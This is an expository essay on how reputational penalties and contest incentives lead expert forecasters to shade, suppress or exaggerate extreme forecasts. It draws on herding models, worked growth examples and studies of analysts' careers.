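# Reputational penalties and the suppression of extreme forecasts among experts

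## Extreme forecasts, honest caution and suppression

Governments and firms plan around forecasts published by economists, epidemiologists, intelligence analysts, engineers and many other specialists. On most questions these forecasts are similar. Few experts, sometimes none, predict a deep recession, a pandemic or a leap in some technology before it happens. Perhaps few of them believe the extreme forecast. Or perhaps many believe it but few say so, because an expert who publicly predicts something outlandish can lose standing, work, funding or influence, even if the prediction proves right. Such a loss is a reputational penalty. Suppression means stating a less extreme forecast than one believes, or keeping the forecast to oneself.

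The two explanations are hard to separate even in a careful survey. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts when computer systems capable of subjective experience might first exist (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median answers were a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If some respondents expected such systems sooner than they were willing to say, short timelines are more common among them than their answers suggest. But Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important, which would bias the forecasts toward earlier dates. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which effect is larger.

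### Belief, statement and outcome

A forecast can be extreme because it is a number far from the consensus (the average or median of experts' published forecasts), such as 6% growth when colleagues forecast around 2%. It can also put an unusually high probability on a tail scenario, an outcome at the edge of what people think possible, usually unlikely and consequential. An expert who gives a depression a 15% chance when her colleagues give it 2% has made an extreme forecast of this kind. Her best guess for growth may still match theirs, in which case a survey that collects only best guesses would not show the disagreement.

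An expert suppresses a forecast when she states something different from what she believes. An ordinary forecasting error is a difference between her statement and the outcome, and it can be large even when she states exactly what she believes. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from having to infer beliefs, since researchers mostly have records of statements and outcomes.

Forecasters can also overstate their beliefs, so dishonest reporting does not always make a forecast more cautious. For an event with no fixed date, such as a war or a volcanic eruption, a forecaster often gets her score as soon as the event happens but otherwise waits years for it. If she prefers her rewards early, she gains by overstating the chance that the event will happen soon. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, derived this incentive mathematically and found strong evidence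 of it in tournament data from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

### A worked example

Suppose economists expect growth of 2% next year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. One economist also has evidence of her own, which the literature calls private information or a private signal. On its own, this evidence indicates growth of 6%, also with a typical error of 2 points. What should her honest forecast be?

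*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models an honest forecast as a weighted average of public information and the forecaster's private signal, with more weight on the more precise source. If public information points to 2%, her signal points to 6%, and the two are equally precise, her honest estimate is 4% (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6). She would need a signal of 10% to honestly forecast 6%.

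Combining the two sources also reduces her uncertainty, from a standard deviation of 2 points to about 1.41. Growth of 6% is now 1.41 standard deviations above her estimate, and the chance of exceeding it is about 8%, up from about 2% before she had her evidence. She now thinks a boom is more than three times as likely as she did before, but a reader who sees only "4%" can't tell that any of this has changed.

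Suppose the forecaster's best estimate is 4%, but she publishes 3% because 4% feels exposed. She is shading, which means reporting a number closer to the commonly expected value than her own best estimate is. A colleague whose private signal was 4% would have a best estimate of 3% and would publish it honestly. Readers who see only the two published forecasts can't tell which one was shaded.

### Why honest forecasts cluster

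Experts on the same subject read the same statistics and papers and often use similar models, so their forecasts will be close together and will tend to be wrong together. Eleven exit polls for India's 2024 general election gave the governing alliance an average of 366 seats, but it won 293. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the polls' common error at 73 seats and the dispersion between them at only 22, and lists herding as one of three candidate explanations. Herding means moving a stated forecast closer to others' forecasts than one's information justifies. The British Polling Council's inquiry found evidence of herding in the final polls before the 2015 general election, but close agreement on a wrong answer is not enough to establish it.

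Standard statistical tests can also indicate herding when forecasters ignore one another. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, used a model to show that this happens if forecasters differ through noise rather than real private information, or if some of them use old information. He then applied the tests to American forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013 and concluded that the pattern of results did not support herding. The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of about 40 economists that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. The survey publishes answers without names, so we can learn rather little from the result about how the same people behave when their names are attached.

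A second reason is the shrinkage in the growth example, where a rational expert pulled a signal of 6% back to 4%. Forecasts made this way vary less than outcomes do. Over many years, the economist's honest forecasts would have a standard deviation of 1.41 points, against 2 for growth itself. The logic goes back to Mincer and Zarnowitz's *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969). If a forecaster has used her information well, her errors are unrelated to her forecasts, so the variance of outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors (in the example, 4 = 2 + 2), and outcomes must vary more than forecasts. Mincer and Zarnowitz concluded that a tendency to underestimate changes is a property of good forecasts.

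Shrinkage does not explain all cautious forecasts, though. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined business forecasts for 1953 to 1963 and found that forecasters underestimated 43 of 64 increases in American national product. They traced this mainly to forecasters repeatedly underestimating growth in series that trended upwards. Shrinkage towards a sensible starting point produces no lasting error in one direction, so part of this underestimation needs another explanation, which might be a mistake.

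Honest forecasts also cluster when forecasters have poor information. If the noise in the economist's signal doubles to 4 points, the same reading of 6% should move her forecast only to 2.8%. Her colleagues, with equally poor signals, will also stay near 2%. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasts can have little dispersion and large errors even without herding.

Averaging makes the consensus even more conservative. Suppose growth really is heading for 6% and a great many economists have independent signals like hers. The signals will centre on 6%, the honest estimates on 4%, and only about one economist in forty will honestly publish 6% or more. The consensus will be 4%, although someone who could see all the signals would forecast very close to 6%. Averaging cancels out the noise in the signals but keeps the allowance each economist made for it. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements,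 Rich and Tracy, 2022) describes the same under-response in the research on survey forecasts, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites work in which the consensus underreacts to news while individual forecasters typically overreact. Marinovic and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The forecasts varied less than actual growth (a standard deviation of 1.62 points against 2.21), yet the fitted model implied that forecasters gave their private information about twice the weight it deserved.

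Overprecision means stating ranges that are too narrow because one is too sure. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that ranges people give with 90% confidence can contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Professionals are also too sure. The Irish Times (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists had 53% confidence in their answers and were right 23% of the time. The survey hides their names, so a wish to please an audience is unlikely to explain the gap.

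The effect can be drastic for tail scenarios. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared the same survey's squared forecast errors with the variances implied by the forecasters' own probabilities. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times those variances. In the growth example, if the economist's stated variance is half what it should be, she gives growth above 6% a chance of about 2% instead of 8%. If it is a quarter, she gives it about 0.2%. She believes the small number she gives, so she isn't suppressing anything. The size of the bias is uncertain, especially for inflation, and it seems to reverse at horizons under a year, where the forecasters were somewhat more accurate than they thought.

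*The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) reviews evidence that when people are unsure of their own judgement, the probabilities they state bunch towards 50:50. This distortion makes them look timid about near-certainties, but it also raises the probability they give to rare events, so it cannot explain why experts would give tail scenarios too little weight.

The last reason is the format of the question. Most published forecasts are single numbers, which leave out the economist's 8%. Clements and colleagues point out that surveys seldom specify which number they want, so a forecaster may report the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely value) of her probability distribution. The choice matters most when the risks are lopsided. For example, an expert might see a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of a crash to −8%. Her mean forecast is 1%,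 but her median and mode are both 2%, as they would be if the crash were impossible. In special surveys by the European Central Bank, most forecasters at first said they reported the mean, but in later rounds more of them named the median or the mode.

The remedy is to ask experts for probabilities. For some variables, the Philadelphia survey divides the possible outcomes into ranges and has each economist spread 100% across them. In May 2024, the panel gave on average a 40% chance that a core measure of inflation would fall between 2.5% and 2.9% that year. These answers show how much weight experts put on extreme outcomes, which a best guess does not show.

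### Why a missed event proves little

After a crash or an epidemic, critics often go back through the forecasts and ask why nobody predicted it. If an economist gave growth above 6% a chance of 8%, and growth then comes in at 7%, she has not made a mistake, because events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Critics can check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Over many forecasts, about 10% of the events she gives a 10% chance should happen. Checking this takes a long record that includes all the occasions on which nothing happened.

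In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated the effect of judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes. In 10,000 trials they compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything knowable about the outcome, with an "extremist" who always added a large constant to the ideal forecast. Over all trials, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. When they kept only the highest 5% or so of outcomes, the extremist looked better, with an average error of 1.16 against the ideal forecaster's 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that a forecaster who expects scrutiny only after a catastrophe therefore has reason to exaggerate its probability.

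An expert who was alone in predicting an extreme event deserves some suspicion. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that an accurate prediction of an extreme event may indicate poor forecasting ability. They base this on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. According to NYU Stern's summary of the research, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions, and they are occasionally right.

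A fairer comparison grades every forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports the probability she actually believes. This removes the reward for shading only if she cares about the score, and many forecasters care more about what employers or colleagues will think.

### What would count as evidence of suppression

The most direct evidence of suppression would be a private forecast more extreme than the one the same person gave publicly, on the same question and at about the same time. Letters, internal memos and confidential briefings sometimes make this comparison possible. The dates matter because the person may have changed her mind between the two forecasts. The recipient matters too, because someone writing to a superior may also tailor the forecast to that reader.

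Researchers can also compare experts' answers under different degrees of anonymity. If comparable experts give more extreme answers when nobody who matters to them can trace the answers, being named was probably holding them back. Finding no difference is weaker evidence against suppression than it may seem, because forecasters often send the anonymous survey the figure they have already prepared for public release, according to people in the industry cited by Marinovic and colleagues. A difference may not reflect candour either, since some economists think people take less care when they cannot be held to account.

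The remaining kind of evidence is a career penalty for extreme forecasts. An analyst who loses her job after a wild forecast misses badly may have been fired for being wrong, which is how a market for forecasts ought to work. But if, among forecasters of similar accuracy, those who strayed further from the consensus lost jobs or clients more often, they were probably penalized for straying. That would show that forecasters have a motive to suppress extreme forecasts, but not that they act on it. They also have a motive to publish them, because a single correct call that nobody else made can build a career.

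## What theory predicts when forecasters care about reputation

Economists have modelled why forecasters might hide an extreme forecast and why they might publish one. Most of the models start from career concerns, meaning that people behave differently now because they want future employers or clients to think they are capable. The forecasters in these models don't care what readers do with a forecast. They misreport only because they want to look well informed.

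### Being wrong in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) examines why managers copy one another's investments and ignore good information of their own. In the model, a leader and then a follower decide whether to invest in a project that will succeed or fail. Each manager is smart or dumb, but nobody knows which, including the managers. Smart managers get a private signal that tends to be right, while dumb managers get noise. Employers then see both decisions and the project's result, and revise their opinion of each manager.

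Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they read the same evidence and a project's outcome is partly unpredictable. Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes smart agents in her lecture slides, *Reputational Herding*, as observing "a piece of the same truth". Two managers who agree are therefore more likely to be smart, even if the project goes badly.

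Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are smart, their signals are right 80% of the time, and all smart managers get the same signal. A dumb manager's signal is a coin toss, and good and bad projects are equally common. The leader declines the project, but the follower's signal is good. If the market assumes that each manager acts on his own signal, it will give the follower these chances of being smart:

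| Follower's decision | If he turns out right | If he turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the leader | 65% | 46% |
| Goes his own way | 53% | 13% |

The two signals contradict each other, so the follower thinks success and failure are equally likely. His rating would average 33% if he followed his own signal and about 56% if he copied. This is because being wrong along with someone else leaves his rating close to the 50% he started with, while being wrong alone ruins it. He therefore copies, so nobody learns that his signal was good.

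In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this result usually doesn't require the shared mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein had believed it did. Suppose the signals are independent and everyone initially gives the project a 60% chance of success. The leader gets a good signal and invests, then the follower gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so the chance of success is still 60%, and the follower invests because he will probably look right. If a failure costs twice what a success earns, an owner who had seen both signals would have told him to decline.

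Copying can also be sincere. An investor who cares only about profit may follow other people because their decisions contain information, and if those decisions have persuaded him, he isn't suppressing a different view. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this kind of herding can occur without the reputational kind, and vice versa.

### Shading for a trusting audience

Forecasters who publish at the same time cannot copy a leader, but they know what the public expects. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, worked out how such a forecaster behaves when she wants a reputation for good private information. The growth example fits their model exactly: the public figure is 2%, the economist's signal is 6%, and her honest forecast is 4%.

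Her readers can't see her signal, but they know the public figure of 2%. If they think she is honest, they can work out that her signal was 6%, because her forecast of 4% is halfway between the two. When the official growth figure comes out, they compare it with that 6%, because her private signal is what she adds to what everyone knew.

The economist expects growth of 4%, so she expects her signal to look 2 points too high. She would look best informed if readers thought her signal had been 4%. An honest economist with that signal would publish 3%, so she publishes 3% too. She expects this to make her look better informed, because it cuts the expected squared distance between growth and her apparent signal from 6 to 2. But it also raises the expected squared error of her published forecast from 2 to 3.

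In general, if an honest forecast puts weight *w* on the signal, the shaded forecast puts weight *w*² on it. Here *w*² is a quarter, so she publishes 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3%. She shades more when her evidence is weaker. If her signal has a typical error of 4 points, *w* is only 0.2, and she publishes about 2.2% instead of the honest 2.8%. That hides four fifths of her disagreement with the public figure, up from half. She would have no reason to shade if her signal were perfect or if the public had no prior expectation.

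The result depends on how readers judge her. If they committed in advance to grading her on the gap between her published number and the outcome, she would do best by publishing 4%. The result also depends on her knowing no more about her own ability than readers do. Within those limits, *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) proved that full honesty fails for almost any combination of prior beliefs and rewards, provided that signals vary continuously and are informative about ability. The direction of the bias is less general, but in the paper's main examples experts shift their forecasts towards what people already expect, because they fear that an extreme prediction will look like noise.

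### What survives when readers expect shading

Experienced readers may learn to correct for shading. Suppose they know that an economist with a signal of 6% publishes 3%, so they read a forecast of 3% as a signal of 6%. She now has to publish 2.5% to pass for someone with a signal of 4%. When they correct for that, she has to publish 2.25%, and so on down towards 2%. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that this process can't settle on any rule that lets readers recover her exact signal.

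In an equilibrium, the forecaster does the best she can given how readers interpret her forecast, and readers interpret it correctly. Ottaviani and Sørensen found a cruder equilibrium in which she reveals only whether her signal was above or below the public expectation. In the growth example, every economist with a signal above 2% publishes about 3.1%, and every economist with a lower signal publishes about 0.9%. After a forecast of 3.1%, growth averages 3.1%, so the forecast is no longer biased.

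A lot of information is lost with it. An economist whose signal was 2.1% expects growth of 2.05% but publishes 3.1%. Economists with signals of 6% and 10%, who expect growth of 4% and 6%, would also publish 3.1%. Forecasters with weak evidence exaggerate their expectations and those with strong evidence understate them, and the errors cancel out on average. The loss is greatest in the tail. A reader who sees 3.1% can infer that growth has about a 4.5% chance of exceeding 6%. The economist with the 6% signal would put that chance at 8%, and the one with the 10% signal would put it at 50%.

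Ottaviani and Sørensen had already reached a starker version of this result in *Professional Advice* (1999). They found that even if an expert can send any message she likes, readers can learn at most which way her evidence points. She can't credibly tell them how strong it is, because every expert would like to appear to have better evidence than she does.

Sometimes an expert can't convey even the direction of her evidence. If public opinion already leans heavily one way, an expert who wants to look right will agree with it whatever her evidence, and readers who know this will ignore her. In the 1999 model with two possible outcomes, this happens whenever the public gives one of them less than a one-in-three chance, however good the expert's reputation. Nearly every tail scenario falls in that range. Similarly, when experts speak in turn, each informative opinion makes the public surer,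 until later experts have nothing credible to add.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that an expert generally can't convey any information in equilibrium if the audience has to judge her before anyone knows the outcome, as can happen with long-range forecasts. Her reputation then can't depend on whether she was right, so she has no reputational incentive to report what her evidence suggests.

These results assume that experts care only about reputation, which is true of few people. An expert who also cares about accuracy for its own sake can reveal more, though her forecasts may keep some of the conservative bias. The model in *Professional Advice* also limits how strong any one signal can be. With the bell-shaped distributions in the growth example, economists can always convey at least the direction.

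### Contests and publicity

Forecasters have the opposite incentive when readers remember only who came closest. The *Wall Street Journal* usually writes about the most accurate economist in its forecasting survey, and coming second is worth much less. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a contest among a very large number of forecasters who publish simultaneously. A forecaster wins if growth equals her forecast, and she splits the prize with everyone else who chose the same number.

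The forecaster thinks growth of 4% is most likely, but 4.1% is almost as likely, so forecasting slightly higher barely reduces her chance of being right. It also means she would share the prize with fewer rivals if she won, because they all give some weight to the public figure of 2% and fewer of them forecast growth far from it. She therefore exaggerates and forecasts more than 4%. Moving away from other people's forecasts to stand out is called anti-herding.

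Her rivals reason the same way, so their forecasts spread out and she has less reason to move further. The incentives balance when the weight *C* on her signal satisfies (1 − *C*)τ = *C*²ν, where τ is the precision of the signal (one divided by its variance) and ν is the precision of the public information. If the precisions are equal, *C* is about 0.62, and an economist with a signal of 6% publishes roughly 4.5%. The table compares her forecasts under each set of incentives, given that signal.

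| Incentive | Signal's typical error is 2 points | Signal's typical error is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| None: honest forecast | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Reputation, trusting readers | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Reputation, readers who expect shading | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Winner-take-all contest | 4.5% | 3.6% |

When her evidence is poor, contest incentives almost double the gap between her forecast and the public figure. But readers who understand the contest can undo the exaggeration and recover her signal exactly, which they can't do with the crude forecasts in the third row. Anyone who wants to use contests to remedy shading has to weigh this advantage against the distortion.

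Forecasters in a contest exaggerate because the prize depends only on who comes closest, not simply because they have rivals. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who care about their standing relative to colleagues behave just as they would alone, provided their signals are independent and each maximises her expected pay-off. Marinovic and colleagues combine reputation and a contest prize in one model and find that the two incentives cancel out at a single balance between them. If reputation matters more than it does at that balance, forecasters shade their forecasts, and if the prize matters more, they exaggerate.

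Forecasts can spread out even when forecasters have no private information. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all agree on the probability of every outcome and know what their colleagues are about to publish. An employer pays each a base wage, minus a penalty that grows with the squared error of the forecast, plus a bonus for publicity. The publicity goes to whoever forecasts the correct number, and multiple winners share it.

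Forecasters who agree on the probabilities all publish the average expected outcome if only accuracy counts, but spread their forecasts in proportion to those probabilities if only publicity counts. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that one growth rate has a 20% chance and another a 1% chance. Twenty will forecast the first rate and one will forecast the second. Each of the twenty has a 20% chance of a twentieth of the publicity, and the one has a 1% chance of all of it, so their expected rewards are equal. In the growth example without private signals, about two forecasters in a hundred would publish figures above 6%, although all of them think 2% is the most likely outcome.

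Laster and colleagues argue that business journalism supports this behaviour. Publications need economists to keep supplying free forecasts, so they praise the winner and don't criticise the worst performers. The winner's reward can be substantial. When Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the best forecast in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. The model implies that independent consultants, who depend on publicity, should deviate most from the consensus, and economists at banks and industrial companies should stay closest to it.

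### Young and established forecasters

The shading result assumed that the economist doesn't know how good she is. If she does know, she has a reason to exaggerate. Able forecasters trust their signals more, so their honest forecasts lie further from the public expectation on average. A bold forecast is therefore a sign of ability, which less able forecasters can imitate by exaggerating.

This also gives an expert some room to contradict a settled public opinion. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when experts know their own ability, they can convey some information however lopsided the prior odds are. Only the most confident experts will contradict a near-certain view, so doing so makes them look able, which protects their reputation if they turn out to be wrong.

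Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes a series of decisions about one project. At first he exaggerates his own information to look like a fast learner. Later he changes his investments too little when new information arrives. Forecasters who behaved this way would make extreme forecasts as newcomers and stick too closely to their old forecasts as veterans.

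The opposite age pattern is equally plausible. Ottaviani and Sørensen, following a suggestion by Avery and Chevalier, reason that young forecasters know little about their own ability and so should shade their forecasts, while older ones have learned that they are good and should exaggerate. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* adds that people with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome is less damaging to them. The predictions differ partly because experience can teach a forecaster how good she is but also gives her a record of past positions to defend.

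### The pay-off to a warning

Many important forecasts reach the public as a plain warning. In the simplest version of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an expert gets evidence for or against an event and can say only yes or no. If her evidence is right 80% of the time, honest answers are possible only when the public puts the chance of the event between 20% and 80%.

Suppose the public gives an epidemic a chance of just under 3%, and an expert has evidence that points to one. She should now think it about 10% likely, almost four times the public figure. But the epidemic still probably won't happen, so she is most likely to look right if she answers "no", and she stays silent about her alarming evidence.

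In that model, the expert gains as much from being right about a disaster as from being right about a quiet year. In practice the rewards may differ a great deal. The table below gives invented rewards and penalties for an expert who thinks a disaster is 10% likely. Silence before a quiet year counts as zero. The expected value of warning is 0.1 × credit − 0.9 × blame for a false alarm, and the expected value of silence is −0.1 × blame for having said nothing.

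| Situation | Credit for a correct warning | Blame for a false alarm | Blame for silence before a disaster | Warn | Stay silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues are silent too and share the blame | 5 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | Silence |
| Even a correct warning earns no thanks | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Silence |
| An inquiry would single her out for silence | 5 | 1 | 10 | −0.4 | −1.0 | Warning |
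| A correct lone warning brings fame | 12 | 1 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | Warning |
| People soon forget false alarms | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | Warning |

If she thinks an event is 10% likely, she gains by warning only if the credit for a correct warning plus the blame for silence exceeds nine times the blame for a false alarm. At 50%, the sum only has to exceed the blame for a false alarm, but at 2% it has to exceed 49 times that blame. She therefore stays silent about rare events even where people treat false alarms fairly leniently. Shared blame makes silence more attractive because, as Scharfstein and Stein argue, she is blamed less for being wrong when others are wrong too. Successful prevention also discourages warnings, because if the authorities act on hers and avert the disaster, she may be blamed for a false alarm.

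These pay-offs need not match what the public needs. If precautions cost 1 and would avert a loss of 50, the public benefits from hearing about a 10% chance of disaster, and even about a chance slightly above 2%. Other pay-offs produce too many warnings. A commentator who would become famous for a correct call, and whose false alarms people forget, gains by warning of disasters she thinks only 2% likely (with the fame and forgetfulness figures from the table, 0.02 × 12 − 0.98 × 0.2 is just above zero). So neither a warning nor silence is a reliable guide to what an expert believes unless one also knows her incentives.

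Stating a 10% chance of disaster would protect a forecaster's reputation only if her audience keeps a record of her forecasts and doesn't read the number as a prediction that the disaster will happen.

### Rival predictions

The theories differ most clearly in how outcomes should compare with forecasts. If economists forecast honestly, growth should average 4% after they publish 4%. If they shade their forecasts for trusting readers, growth should average 4% after they publish 3%, so outcomes will tend to lie further from the public expectation than the forecasts did. If they are competing for a prize, growth should average 4% after they publish 4.5%. The correlation between the forecast and its error (forecast minus outcome) is therefore zero under honesty, negative under shading, and positive in a contest.

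To run this test, researchers need a good measure of what the public expected when each forecast came out. They also have to allow for surprises that hit every forecaster at once, since fifty economists who missed the same oil shock don't provide fifty independent pieces of evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that shrinkage makes even honest forecasts too low in booms and too high in slumps, so this pattern isn't proof of herding, although the popular press often treats it as such.

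The spread of forecasts is a weaker clue to which theory is right, but the theories do predict different spreads when private information is nearly worthless. Honest and shaded forecasts then nearly match the forecast based on public information alone, while forecasts made to win a contest stay about as spread out as the possible outcomes.

Another test is to compare forecasters at different career stages. If forecasters shade towards the consensus because they don't know their own ability, newcomers should stay closer to it than veterans, whereas Prendergast and Stole's model implies the reverse. Anonymity should make forecasts more extreme if concern for reputation had kept them near the consensus, and less extreme if forecasters had been exaggerating to impress an audience. Marinovic and colleagues warn, though, that their theory makes no prediction for anonymous surveys, where a forecaster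 gains nothing from any particular answer.

When readers are wary, forecasters give only crude forecasts, and this distortion is the hardest to detect. The forecasts are right on average and uncorrelated with their errors, so they pass the usual test for honesty even though the forecaster has not revealed how strong her evidence is. To detect the distortion, a researcher would have to obtain her private evidence and show that it predicts the outcome better than her published forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen concede that researchers rarely have access to such evidence.

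## Careers and published forecasts of analysts and economists

Reputation can push a forecaster towards the consensus or away from it, so researchers have studied what forecasters did and what happened to their careers. The best records come from Wall Street. Brokerage houses employ analysts who each follow a few companies and forecast those companies' earnings, and the I/B/E/S database stores the forecasts under a code for each analyst and employer. Companies report their earnings soon afterwards, so researchers can see how far an analyst strayed from the consensus, how accurate she was, and whether she was still forecasting a year later.

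### Job loss among young analysts

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested whether bold forecasts, meaning forecasts that deviate from the consensus, hurt analysts' careers. They found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, even after the study controlled for accuracy.

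Inexperienced analysts behaved as if they knew this, deviating less from the consensus than experienced analysts, issuing forecasts later, and revising them more often. This fits the theory that newcomers shade their forecasts toward the consensus because they don't yet know how good they are, but not Prendergast and Stole's model, in which newcomers exaggerate.

Beginners' honest forecasts might also be close to the consensus, because beginners probably have poorer information. Analysts who survive to become veterans are likely to be the better ones, whose honest forecasts are further from the consensus. The job losses are harder to explain this way, and they are the stronger part of the evidence.

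Analysts who disappear from the database weren't always dismissed, however. Some may have left for better jobs, and Hong and Kubik (2003) acknowledge in *Analyzing the Analysts* that it is difficult to find out what happens to analysts who leave the profession. They also cite work by Lamont, later published in 2002, which found that among economists who forecast the whole economy, the younger ones also stayed closer to the consensus.

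Marcelino's master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (2015), repeated the analysis with American data from 1983 to 2013. Marcelino counted analysts as having lost their jobs if they stopped submitting forecasts, as about 345 did each year. She argued that few of them would have left to work for investment funds. Bold analysts were again more likely to stop forecasting than analysts of similar accuracy who stayed near the consensus, and experience again offered some protection. But the effect was smaller than in the original study, and it weakened after 2003, by which time American regulators had introduced rules on conflicts of interest and selective disclosure. After 2003, boldness also mattered more for an analyst's chances of moving to a larger bank. The rules may have caused these changes, but so may other developments on Wall Street in those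 years.

### Optimists and pessimists

A bold forecast can be higher or lower than the consensus, and brokerage houses treated the two differently. Hong and Kubik followed 12,336 analysts at 619 houses between 1983 and 2000. They couldn't observe pay, so they measured success by moves between ordinary houses and prestigious ones such as Goldman Sachs. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down.

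Optimism seems to have helped even more. Among analysts of similar accuracy, those who often forecast earnings above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Optimists' own firms were also more likely to assign them important stocks, although this effect was smaller.

The likely reason is that optimistic forecasts help brokerage houses earn commissions when clients buy shares and fees when companies hire them to sell new ones. If an analyst covered companies whose shares her own employer had underwritten, her risk of moving down depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the preceding decade. Hong and Kubik cite Jonathan Cohen, a Merrill Lynch analyst who valued technology companies by traditional methods and couldn't accept their managers' projections. He left, and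 Merrill Lynch hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to accept them.

In 1999, an analyst who privately expected technology companies' earnings to collapse had good reason to keep quiet, while one who exaggerated the boom may have helped her career. The pessimist risked a reputational penalty, but that penalty came from employers with something to sell, and most economists and epidemiologists don't work for such employers.

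### Accuracy of bold forecasts

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, divided analysts' forecasts into bold ones and herding ones and found that the bold ones were more accurate. This suggests that employers who get rid of bold analysts are not simply removing reckless ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they were experienced, had been accurate before, worked for a large brokerage house and followed few industries. One would expect these analysts to know something that others don't.

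Clement and Tse also found that revisions were more closely related to the remaining errors in herding forecasts than in bold ones. They concluded that analysts who herd leave out some of their private information, while bold forecasts include it more fully. Shading would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if analysts only half believed their own evidence.

Analysts may also make bold forecasts as a gamble. They compete for places in an annual "all-star" ranking and for rewards within their firms. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, studied these contests from 1991 to 2007 and found that analysts who were behind partway through were more likely than the leaders to make bolder forecasts afterwards. The effect was stronger among inexperienced analysts and near the end of the contest. So beginners may generally stay close to the consensus but abandon it when they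 are behind and have little to lose.

### How a herding test works

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal shading even without information about careers. In the earlier example, an economist expects growth of 4% when the public figure is 2%. If she publishes 4%, growth should exceed her forecast half the time. That share should rise to about 76% if she shades her forecast to 3%, and fall to about 36% if she exaggerates and publishes 4.5%.

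A researcher can therefore count how often the outcome exceeded forecasts that were above the consensus, and how often it fell short of forecasts that were below it. Forecasters seem to be herding if the two shares average well over 50%, and anti-herding if they average well under 50%. Using both groups guards against common shocks. An unexpected recession makes the high forecasts look exaggerated and the low ones look shaded toward the consensus, and the two effects tend to cancel out.

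Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose economists have no private information and should all forecast 2% growth, but half of them publish 2.5% and half 1.5% because they use slightly different models. Growth will exceed 2.5% only about 40% of the time, and fall below 1.5% just as often. The economists look as if they are trying to stand out, although none of them considered anyone else's forecast.

Slow updating has a similar effect. Suppose news arrives that should raise everyone's forecast from 2% to 4%, but half of the economists haven't revised theirs yet. Growth will exceed the up-to-date forecasts half the time, as it should, but it will fall below the old forecasts only about 8% of the time. The average of the two rates is 29%, which again looks like anti-herding.

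Clements treats forecasters as herding if they give other people's views the wrong weight, whether this moves their forecasts towards those views or away from them. He also shows that forecasts can test positive for herding for several other innocent reasons. Forecasters may hold different beliefs about long-run growth, or they may dislike some errors more than others. For example, an economist whose clients suffer most when inflation is higher than predicted may sensibly publish a forecast on the high side.

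He also questions whether economists have much private information, since it is unclear where they would get it. If they have little, most of their disagreement is noise, and false alarms should be common. Company analysts, who follow a few firms closely, are more likely to know something that others don't.

### Forecasters who stand out

Several tests suggest that analysts exaggerate in their forecasts. Marcelino's thesis cites Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), who reported that analysts tend to anti-herd. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, used two statistical methods and found that analysts on average give too much weight to their private information.

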